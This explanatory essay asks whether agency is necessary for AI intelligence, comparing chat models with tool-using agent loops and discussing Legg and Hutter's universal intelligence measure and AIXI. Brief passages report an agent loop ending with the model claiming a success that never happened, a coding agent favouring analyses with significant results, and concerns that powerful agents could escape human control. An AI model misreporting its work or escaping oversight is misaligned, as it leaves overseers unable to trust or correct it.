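# Is agency necessary for intelligence in AI systems?

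## What "agency", "intelligence" and "necessary" mean in this question

Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals and to adjust those actions based on their results. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether a machine needs agency to be intelligent. Many of them have defined intelligence in terms of agents, as the ability to reach goals. Large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, made the question more pressing because they could answer hard questions without pursuing any task of their own between questions.

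In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals, because they think powerful agents could escape human control. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper by the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton, calls agency a core element of how AI systems become more intelligent. If AI systems cannot become more intelligent without agency, which is the strongest reading of that claim, the Scientist AI is either impossible or not very capable.

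AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins. Bengio and colleagues list this task among the narrow domains where AI already does significantly better than people. Chai and Railton observe that people do not usually consider AlphaFold an agent, since it only predicts. They think a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to be an agent if it learns a map of a room by wandering at random, starts up now and then to check the floor for dust, and switches itself on or off as the dust level changes.

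Most people would probably call the protein program more intelligent than the vacuum, though the vacuum is fairly clearly more of an agent. This does not yet show that intelligence is possible without agency. The vacuum shows only that a little agency is not enough for much intelligence. The protein program is the relevant case, but someone who thinks intelligence requires agency can reply that the program is an excellent instrument, not an intelligent thing. Whether that reply works depends on how the terms are defined.

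### Agency, from thermostats to persons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out that agency in the broadest sense is nearly everywhere, because anything that causes a change in something else can be said to act on it. AI textbooks use a slightly narrower definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Thermostats and motion-sensitive light switches both qualify, though Chai and Railton place such devices at the lowest level of agency because they have only a fixed set of responses.

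More demanding definitions require an agent to pursue a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of "minimal agency" on which bacteria are agents whose goal is their own continued existence. That account also requires a metabolism, so it excludes all current machines. Since Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, philosophers have mostly used a stricter sense, in which an agent acts intentionally and for reasons. On Davidson's early view, a reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Harry Frankfurt added that persons, unlike other agents, also have desires about which of their desires should move them to act.

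*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) defines agency near this top end, as requiring an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. It argues that AI systems have no agency because people set their purposes and because the systems behave deterministically. The point about purposes has some force, since people do supply the end goals of most present systems. The point about determinism is weaker because, on the standard causal theory of action, beliefs and desires cause human intentional actions too.

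The answer depends on where agency begins on this scale. If thermostats are agents, agency is trivially necessary for machine intelligence, because any computer that takes an input and returns an output counts as an agent. If only conscious, responsible persons are agents, the claim that intelligence needs agency implies that no machine is intelligent yet. The dispute worth having is about the middle of the scale, where an agent is a system that chooses among actions to reach a goal and corrects itself. The core of agency in this sense is goal-directedness, the tendency to favour some outcomes over others and to select behaviour that brings them about.

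### Agency as a profile

Even in the middle of the scale, "is it an agent?" is a poor question, because agency has several parts and a system can have some without others. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, each a matter of degree, and treat every agent as a point in a space with those seven dimensions. They do not score their two example machines on each capacity, but their definitions and brief descriptions suggest roughly the following, though some cells are debatable.

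| Capacity in Chai and Railton's list | Protein-structure program | Room-mapping vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the environment, of its own state and of the behaviours open to it | Partial: proteins, but no behaviours of its own | Partial: a map and a dust level |
| Goal-directedness: having goals or values and directing resources at them | Doubtful | Low: a clean floor |
| Expectation: assigning expected values to possible behaviours | None | Little or none |
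| Decision-making: selecting and starting behaviour by expected value or another criterion | None | Low: starts and stops by dust level |
| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time | None | Little or none |
| Learning: revising expectations when outcomes differ from them | In training, but not from acting | Low: builds its map by moving about |
| Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control | Almost nothing to exercise | Fairly high, within one task |

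The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gets by with five dimensions and says more about where each begins.

- Goal-directedness begins when a system aims for certain states in many different situations and holds to them under disturbance. At a high level, the system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and works out the best action from the two.
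- Autonomy begins with the ability to start behaving unprompted. It grows as the system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human in between.
- Planning begins when a system has learned that some outcomes are worth having only for what they lead to.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung's proposal is that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

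The vacuum has minimal goal-directedness and autonomy, and no planning or intentionality. It scores high on efficacy because it removes real dust without help. The protein program scores nothing on the last four dimensions. On Dung's account, one system has "higher agency" than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on some. The vacuum clearly meets this condition when compared with the protein program, but most comparisons between AI systems will be less clear.

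Whether the protein program is an agent at all depends on goal-directedness, which Dung makes a precondition for the other four. Dung's examples support different answers. A pocket calculator has no goals, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. A large language model has the goal of accurate text prediction, because attributing that goal is the best way to predict what the model will do. The protein program has no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining either, but attributing a goal to it is still the best way to predict what it will do.

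Bengio and colleagues use a stricter test: a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits its data has no preference, but it gains one if its designers make one category count twice as much as another. By this test, a language model that has learned only to match human text has no goals, although later training on human feedback typically gives it some. This test seems better for the present question, because the looser standard treats predicting well as a goal and so counts every good predictor as an agent.

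### Two senses of intelligence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about 70 definitions. Ten of the 18 from AI researchers mention goals or ends, such as Ben Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments". None of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts does. They describe intelligence in terms of learning, reasoning, understanding and applying knowledge. Most of the psychologists' definitions are similar to these, but David Wechsler's includes both purposeful action and rational thought. Among the AI researchers who don't mention goals, Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems.

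"Intelligence" commonly means either success in reaching goals or the capacity to understand, infer and solve problems. Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They think this definition covers the second sense too, because an agent must learn and understand to succeed in many environments. But if success requires understanding, it doesn't follow that anything that understands must be pursuing a goal.

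A definition in terms of agents and environments is also hard to apply to some programs. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) points out that image and video generators often have no clearly marked environment in which to act. But the rival definitions are not neutral either. Bengio and colleagues define intelligence as acquiring and using knowledge, and count goal-directedness and the ability to act as separate ingredients of agency, so their definition already allows intelligence without agency.

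If intelligence means understanding, the protein program is highly capable in one narrow area and the vacuum has almost no intelligence. If it means achieving goals, the vacuum succeeds modestly in one kind of environment, while the protein program can't be scored at all if it has no goals. Neither machine comes near the breadth people usually mean by general intelligence. Language models are a harder test for both sides because they have breadth, but it is unclear whether they are agents.

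### Autonomy and consciousness

Autonomy is the degree to which a system works without step-by-step human direction. Both lists above include it as one part of agency, but writers often use the word to mean agency as a whole. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its scenarios vary.

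Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy with two examples. A system that can only call a calculator has low agency because it can do so little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background and processes many sums unsupervised. A system with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can change without changing the model or its tools. If so, requiring a system to ask its owner for permission does not make it less intelligent.

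Working unsupervised is also different from having goals of one's own. A driverless taxi handles the traffic by itself, but the passenger chooses the destination.

Dung distinguishes agency from consciousness, partly because consciousness is so hard to investigate that any definition of agency based on it would be just as hard to apply. None of Dung's five dimensions of agency involves experience, so a being could in principle score the maximum on all of them and feel nothing. Whether such a being could exist is an open empirical question. Chai and Railton see little reason to think present AI agents have conscious experience, but they leave open whether problem-solving as broad as a human's would require it.

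### Four things "necessary" can mean

Strictly, agency is necessary for intelligence only if nothing without agency is intelligent. Much of the evidence offered for this claim supports only a weaker one. For example, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that any agent with motivation, the ability to predict the effects of its actions, an understanding of causality, and the ability to learn from experience counts as intelligent under five established definitions. That would make the four properties together sufficient for intelligence, but a system without motivation might still be intelligent.

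Agency may also depend on intelligence. Dung holds that planning and acting for reasons require some intelligence. If so, the most accomplished agents would all be intelligent, even if agency did nothing to make them intelligent.

People who say that intelligence needs agency may be making any of four claims, and later sections test each.

People who call agency necessary for intelligence may mean that it is part of what "intelligence" means. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reviews definitions of artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and concludes that they rest on agency as well as generality. No experiment could refute this kind of claim, but a system without agency that we otherwise have good reason to call intelligent would count against it. Usage is also unsettled. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) finds that people apply three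 criteria: using AI methods, operating as an agent, and reproducing human cognitive abilities. Molina is not fully satisfied with any of them.

A different claim is that a system needs agency to acquire intelligence. Chai and Railton's argument that acting is a primary way of learning concerns this claim. Even if the claim is true, a machine could be intelligent without still having agency, if it learned by acting and afterwards only answered questions. Language models are a harder case because they learn from text that human agents wrote, so one has to decide whether other agents' experience can meet the requirement.

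Another claim is that intelligent work requires agency. A self-driving taxi, for example, has to choose when to turn and brake because its passenger could not specify all of those choices in advance. Predicting a protein's structure requires no such choices, which suggests that the answer will vary by task. Researchers can measure this by comparing how much the same model gets done with and without a goal, memory and tools. Even a large gain would not settle whether intelligence itself requires agency, because someone who thinks of intelligence as understanding can say that the model was just as intelligent before but had less opportunity to use its intelligence.

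The weakest claim logically, and perhaps the most important for safety, is that agency is hard to avoid in practice. Dung notes strong financial and scientific incentives to build more agentic systems, and Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for them. It may also be easy to turn a predictor into an agent, since a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal and have ordinary software carry out the answers. One can accept all this and still think that intelligence without agency is possible. Bengio and colleagues hold roughly this position, which is why they also want the Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail on the agents that other people build.

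## How a chat model differs from a system with goals, memory and tools

A language model predicts text, and a program can run that text as commands, so ordinary software can turn the model into an agent. A chat model replies to each message and has no task of its own between messages. An agent system runs the same kind of model in a loop with a goal, memory and tools, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Most of the difference lies in the code around the model, although training increasingly matters too.

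### How a chat model produces a reply

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. In its example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

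Suppose someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window.

1. The chat program assembles the text for the model. It starts with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "answer concisely and correctly", and adds any earlier conversation and then the question.
2. The program splits this text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers that the model's neural network can process.
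3. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. "Charles" should get a high one.
4. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.
5. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again. After "Charles", "Darwin" becomes very likely.
6. The process stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply, or when the text reaches a maximum length.

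*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) sets out the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the probabilities for "So long and thanks for" hold at T = 1, and the four words are the only candidates, lowering T to 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Raising T to 2 gives 0.35 and 0.15. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, although nothing about the model has changed in between.

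A model trained only to predict text can answer questions because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. But it may continue a request instead of fulfilling it. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", a reasonable guess at the next line in a list of exercises. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on judgements about which of two responses is better.

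A chat model generates text in a kind of loop, where each token becomes input to the next step. This loop feeds back only the model's own output. The model can correct an earlier line in a long calculation, but it cannot use the loop to check whether a file exists or a program runs.

### What happens between messages

When the reply ends, the computation for that conversation ends too. Anthropic tells developers that the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so they have to send the full conversation history with each request. If the user's next question is "When did he publish it?", the chat program sends the first question, the reply and the new question together. The model can connect "he" with Darwin only because Darwin's name is in that text.

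A chat model's "memory" of a conversation is a transcript that the chat program keeps. If the program deletes a message, the model writes its next reply as if nobody had sent that message. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change during the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn a new task from examples in a conversation, but it loses what it learned from them when the conversation ends.

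The amount of transcript a model can take is also limited. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens and the whole transcript is resent each time, the tenth request contains about 10,000 tokens and the ten requests together contain about 55,000. Providers reduce the computation needed by saving results for the part of the text that has not changed. These results persist between messages, but they only reduce the computation needed for the next reply. The model does not work on the user's question in the meantime.

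### Adding the parts one at a time

The code that turns a model into an agent system is called a scaffold. It stores memory, runs tools and calls the model again. Many engineers now prefer the word "harness". Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the code that executes the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that this distinction doesn't hold in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI that improves itself, treats the two words as synonyms for every fixed part of an agent other than the model's weights.

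The simplest part to add is a standing goal, such as "keep all the tests in this project passing". It can be a sentence that the scaffold puts into the context on every call. The goal gives later outputs a fixed standard to meet, so it makes little difference to a model with none of the other parts, which still answers once and stops. Whether training also gives models goals of their own is a separate question.

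Information that must outlast the context window may be kept in a folder of notes or a database. The scaffold saves information there, searches it and copies what looks relevant back into the context, because the model can only use what is in its context or its weights. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose identity includes a focus on privacy. In the paper's formal model, that focus is active only when words about privacy appear in the context. Long tasks also require shortening the transcript. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaces the transcript with a smaller version once it passes a set length, presumably losing some detail.

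With tools, the model's output can have effects. Jurafsky and Martin describe the technical change as small: developers add actions, such as a search or a calculation, to the tokens the model can generate. The model outputs text that names the tool and the search terms, and the scaffold reads this text and runs the search. Some tools only retrieve information, while others change things, for example by editing a file or ordering supplies. Mistakes with the second kind can be more serious, because a deletion may be permanent, while a mistaken search only wastes a little time.

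Without a loop, a model with a tool can act only once and can't see the result. The loop adds the tool's result to the context and calls the model again, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* treats it as the most basic part of an agent's infrastructure. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from 2023 in which a model had to work out what device, other than an Apple Remote, could control the program that the remote was made for. A search showed that the program was Front Row. A second search, for "Front Row", found only a list of similar titles and no page of that name, so the model searched for "Front Row (software)" and found the answer, the function keys on a keyboard. Nobody had planned the last search, which the model made because the one before it had failed.

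Finally, a loop needs a stopping rule. In Codex, the loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool request, so it can end with the model reporting a success that never happened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues for comparing the observed state of the world with the objective, rather than only asking the same model whether it succeeded. A scaffold can also stop the loop after a fixed number of calls or at a spending limit.

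### One task, done both ways

A hypothetical online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but it charged a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The shop's programmer wants to find and fix the fault. The steps in this example follow the pattern in Bolin's account of Codex.

With a chat model, the programmer pastes the checkout code into the chat and asks what is wrong. The context for this call contains the system prompt, the question and the code. The code waives the charge if the total is greater than 50, and the model replies that the condition should be "greater than or equal to 50". The programmer makes the change and runs the shop's tests, and an invoice test fails. The model is not running at this point and has no information about the change or the failed test.

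The programmer pastes the error message into the chat. The context now contains the whole conversation plus the error, and the model generates a reply saying that the invoice code may have its own copy of the rule and requesting that file. The programmer pastes it in, and a third call to the model produces the correction. The programmer makes the change, sees all the tests pass and closes the window, so the model never receives the result.

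The programmer asks an agent system, in a single message, to find out why an order of exactly £50 is charged for delivery and to fix the bug. The scaffold provides tools for running tests and for reading and editing files. The test program stops at the first failure.

| Call | What is new in the context | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, list of tools, the programmer's request | Request to run the tests | Runs them; the checkout test fails |
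| 2 | The failed checkout test | Request to read the checkout file | Reads it |
| 3 | The checkout code, with "greater than 50" | Edit to "greater than or equal to 50" | Changes the file |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | Request to run the tests | Runs them; the checkout test passes and the invoice test fails |
| 5 | The failed invoice test | Request to read the invoice file | Reads it |
| 6 | The invoice code, with its own copy of the rule | The same edit in this file | Changes the file |
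| 7 | Confirmation of the edit | Request to run the tests | Runs them; all pass |
| 8 | The passing tests | Message describing the two changes | Shows the message and stops |

Each call also includes everything from the earlier calls. The context contains none of the shop's code until call 3, and nothing in it points to a second copy of the rule until call 5.

The model came up with the same two corrections both times. In the chat, the programmer did the scaffold's work by running the tests, choosing what to paste, making the edits and deciding when to stop. The programmer and the chat model together could reasonably be called an agent system. The important difference is that the model's own outputs largely determine its next input in the agent system, while in the chat a reply can only suggest what to look at next, and the programmer may ignore it.

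### The formal version

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe an agent in the standard notation for sequential decisions:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is what the system observes at step t, mₜ is its memory and aₜ is its action. The policy π maps what the system has observed to its next action, θ stands for the underlying model, and μ is the rule for updating memory. When the action uses a tool, the next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, depends on the current state sₜ and on aₜ.

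At call 5 in the shop example, the observation is the failed invoice test, the memory is the record of the first four calls, and the action is the request to read the invoice file. The update rule adds the test result and the read request to this record. The state includes the contents of the shop's files, which change only after calls 3 and 6.

The first two formulas also fit a chat model. Its observation is the user's message, its memory is the transcript and its action is the reply. But a plain chat model cannot directly change the state of another system. Ali and colleagues report on a global bank's trial of ten agent platforms. The bank's definition of agentic AI excludes such a model because it requires a system to formulate and carry out a sequence of actions that invoke other systems and change their state.

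Researchers can measure how much an agent's actions depend on what it observes. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) had coding agents analyse data, then reset the agents and ran them again on subsamples of the same data. If an agent ignored its results, it would choose a given analysis equally often whether or not the results looked statistically favourable. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search. On data from a well-known economics paper, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time.

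This makes the formal difference concrete. It also shows that responding to results is not always good, because choosing an analysis for its impressive result makes that result less trustworthy. The researchers' correction relies on rerunning the agent as if it had never seen the data, which nobody can do with a human analyst.

The formulas have no separate symbol for the goal, which in practice is usually part of the context. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) adds one, defining an agent by four components, (G, Π, M, E). G is the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs. M is memory that persists across interactions, and E is the interface to the environment, meaning the available actions and observations.

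Foster uses a generator where Ali and colleagues use a policy, and this change excludes many automatic systems. One is the Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired configuration. It has a target, acts without supervision and corrects deviations, but its developers wrote the corrections in advance. In the shop example, nobody wrote the sequence from the checkout file to the invoice file before the run began. Foster treats the difference as a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation, which seems right, since a developer can fix some steps and leave others to the model.

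### Agency in the scaffold and agency in the weights

After the edit at call 3, something had to make the system run the tests again. A developer could write the scaffold so that every edit triggers the tests and every failure triggers another call, or training could make the model likely to request the tests itself. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of agent pipeline-based and the second model-native.

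The action of a pipeline-based agent can be written as a = f(π_θ), where π_θ is the model's own policy and f is the developers' code or prompt, which constrains and redirects it. Early agents mostly worked this way. Developers prompted the model to alternate between reasoning and acting, and used separate programs to summarise the conversation or search old records. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's policy, written as π_agent ≡ π_θ.

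Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is the main method for moving agency into the weights. To train a model on faults like the shop's, developers would let it attempt many such tasks in a loop with tools. They would reward the attempts that ended with all tests passing and adjust the weights to make the outputs in those attempts more likely. One widely used algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the rest. Nobody has to label each step as right or wrong. Sang and colleagues argue that this is the method's great advantage, because complete records of people carrying out long tasks are extremely expensive and often infeasible to produce.

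Training on people's preferences uses reinforcement learning, but it mostly improves single replies. According to Sang and colleagues, training models to plan began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and training them to use tools began with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's K2. Models have also begun to learn when to store information in memory or retrieve it.

The equation π_agent ≡ π_θ is slightly too strong, because even a model with this training only outputs text. The training makes the model tend to output useful next steps, but those steps affect the world only if a scaffold carries them out. Codex, for example, still needs ordinary code to run each command and return the result. Many working systems also remain closer to pipelines. Most of the enterprise deployments that Ali and colleagues saw were workflows, in which developers fix the order of the steps and the model fills in some of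 them.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a test for where a system's objective comes from. If the system stops pursuing its task when researchers remove the harness, or its objective changes substantially when they remove the prompts and checks, the objective came from outside the model. Continuing without the harness does not by itself show that the model has its own objective, because a model with no objective would also keep producing text until it reached an end token.

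The point about carrying on is convincing, but the inference from stopping when the harness is removed seems weaker, because removing the harness also removes the means of doing the task. A carpenter without tools stops building but may still want to finish the table. A more informative test would keep the loop and the tools and remove only the statements of the goal.

### Where the line falls

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats "agentic" as a matter of degree. It lists three factors that make a system more agentic: a complex environment and goals, little supervision, and a design that uses tools or planning or lets the model direct the order of steps. By 2026, several authors were offering sharper definitions.

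*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and concludes that a raw model is not an agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly holds that agency is not in the model alone but emerges when the model works within an environment that organises its activity. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that a harness has four necessary parts, and supports this by removing them one at a time:

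- Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, so it is "a generator, not an agent".
- Without tools, the model can neither perceive nor alter anything outside its context.
- Without a way to manage the context, test results and other outputs pile up until the model performs badly.
- Without controls that don't rely on the model's obedience, the system acts, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reported.

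The loop and the tools are directly relevant to whether a system is an agent, while the controls affect whether anyone should trust it. An agent system with no controls would still choose actions and respond to their results, so Macedo's list is better as a definition of a good harness than as a guide to where agency begins.

Foster says that a stateless language model is not an agent because it has no memory and pursues no goals across interactions. This is plausible for a model that answers a single question, but the model inside Codex is stateless too. Bolin explains that Codex deliberately keeps every request stateless and resends the history. Foster's claim therefore distinguishes models from the systems around them, but it doesn't distinguish the models in chat products from the models in agents. A person who could form no new memories might still finish a long project by keeping a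 notebook, and it would be natural to call that person an agent who needed the notebook. Someone who sees the model in Codex the same way will attribute more of the agency to the model than Foster's definition allows.

Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, draws the distinction from the caller's point of view. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that a program can query. Wang calls an oracle stationary if the same query always has the same probabilities of each response, as with a model that receives a fixed text and keeps nothing afterwards. An agentic oracle can do at least one of two more things: pursue a goal by itself, for example by breaking the query into parts, checking partial results and deciding when to stop, or access an environment such as a set of files. It may also have a hidden state that changes between queries, so that it treats the same query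 differently the next time.

From outside, both kinds of oracle just return a response. If the shop's programmer asked only for an explanation of the delivery charge, an agentic oracle might run the tests, read both files, try out an edit and then return one paragraph. This matters for proposals such as Bengio and colleagues' goal-free Scientist AI, because a system that only answers questions might still use an agent's process to produce the answers. Wang also shows why mistakes can be more serious for an agentic oracle. A wrong response from a stationary oracle usually requires only another query, but an oracle that can alter its environment may take an action that makes the goal unreachable, such as deleting the only copy of the checkout code.

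The definitions differ on whether to include a chat assistant that can search the web but not change anything. Wang's includes it because read-only access to an environment is enough, while the bank's excludes it because the assistant changes no other system's state. Foster's excludes it if it keeps nothing from one interaction to the next. All three would probably include the system that repaired the shop's code and exclude a model that answers once from its weights.

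Many current products fall in this disputed area or beyond it, because chat services now often search the web, run code and save notes about the user between conversations. Anthropic's developer guide *Messages APIの使用* ("Using the Messages API") describes two ways to build with Claude, which are prompting the model directly and using a ready-made agent harness for long-running tasks. "Chat model" and "agent system" therefore describe ways of using a model as much as they describe products. The same model can answer one question in a single call and then work in a loop for an hour on the next, so whether a product is an agent may depend on what its user has asked it to do.

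## The view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, count this among the definitions closest to their own. Russell and Norvig's idea of a rational agent is similar. As Molina explains, such an agent makes the decisions that best serve its goals, given the information and resources it has. A self-driving car chooses its route well if it gets its passenger to the destination quickly and safely, whatever happens inside its computer.

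Legg and Hutter think intelligence results from capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and that other capacities, which humans may lack, could also produce it. In their view, knowledge alone isn't enough for intelligence. A library contains a great deal of knowledge but can't use it for any purpose.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the agent's situation is, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the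 money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player who noticed that the coins were strongly biased would change the guess.

They use rewards because a general test can't assume that a machine understands instructions. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog either, but can feed the dog when it does the right thing.

The score of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

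where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the policy, which here can use the whole history of observations, rewards and actions, and may involve chance.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history of interaction.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
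- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
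- Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour, on average, systems that prefer simple explanations.

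Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with a complexity of 3 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Plain average | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.2375 |

X counts as slightly more intelligent, although Y has the higher plain average, because X does better in the simpler environment.

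This ranking is fragile because complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. If another machine needed 3 bits for A and 2 for B, X would score 0.1625 and Y 0.2875. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change the order, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machines are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor altogether, and without it Y would score higher than X in the toy case.

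Breadth matters more than excellence at one thing. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have paid off after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and tries a random action 10% of the time. They reached these rankings by reasoning about the formula. Nobody can calculate an exact score because no program can compute K for every environment. Any practical test would have to use an approximation.

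### AIXI, the policy with the highest score

AIXI, which Hutter defined before the measure existed, is the policy that maximizes Υ. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that made them likely and lower the probability of the rest. It then takes the action that would bring the most future reward, averaged over all the environments.

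The toy case can illustrate one step of this. The weights of 1/4 and 1/8 make A twice as probable as B, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. AIXI would expect a reward of about 0.67 from X and 0.63 from Y, so it would start with X. Suppose it then makes an observation that has probability 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. The probability of A falls to 0.4 and that of B rises to 0.6. If X and Y still offer the same rewards, the expected reward is now 0.48 for X and 0.74 for Y, so AIXI switches to Y. The full version does this for infinitely many environments and every possible course of action, which no computer could do.

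*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter helped to write, points out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. An action that reveals more about the environment is worth taking if the information will raise later rewards, and AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough. The report also stresses that AIXI is best only on average, so other policies can beat it in particular environments. Because AIXI is a method of learning, the report compares it with a language model's design and training algorithm, not with a finished model.

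### Does the measure show that intelligence requires agency?

The main objection is that the measure presupposes an agent. Every term in the sum contains a policy that chooses actions, so a system that takes no actions has no score. This follows from what Legg and Hutter chose to measure, so it isn't evidence that intelligence requires agency.

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective, but they think its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This seems right about a system that never produces output, but wrong about a predictor, because people can check and use its predictions.

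Legg and Hutter's own survey of intelligence tests includes one that could check this, the C-Test by José Hernández-Orallo. It asks for the missing letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and grades each problem by its complexity. It has produced plausible results with human test-takers. Legg and Hutter present it as the counterpart of their own measure for passive environments, where the system only observes. In those environments, the counterpart of AIXI is Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that also gives simpler hypotheses more weight. They object that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". That may be true, but they thereby accept that a system that only observes can have insight.

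AIXI combines a predictor, Solomonoff induction, with a planner that chooses actions. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work showing that the predictor could in principle provide most of AIXI's capability. If so, much of AIXI's intelligence would remain without the planner, which is the part that makes it an agent.

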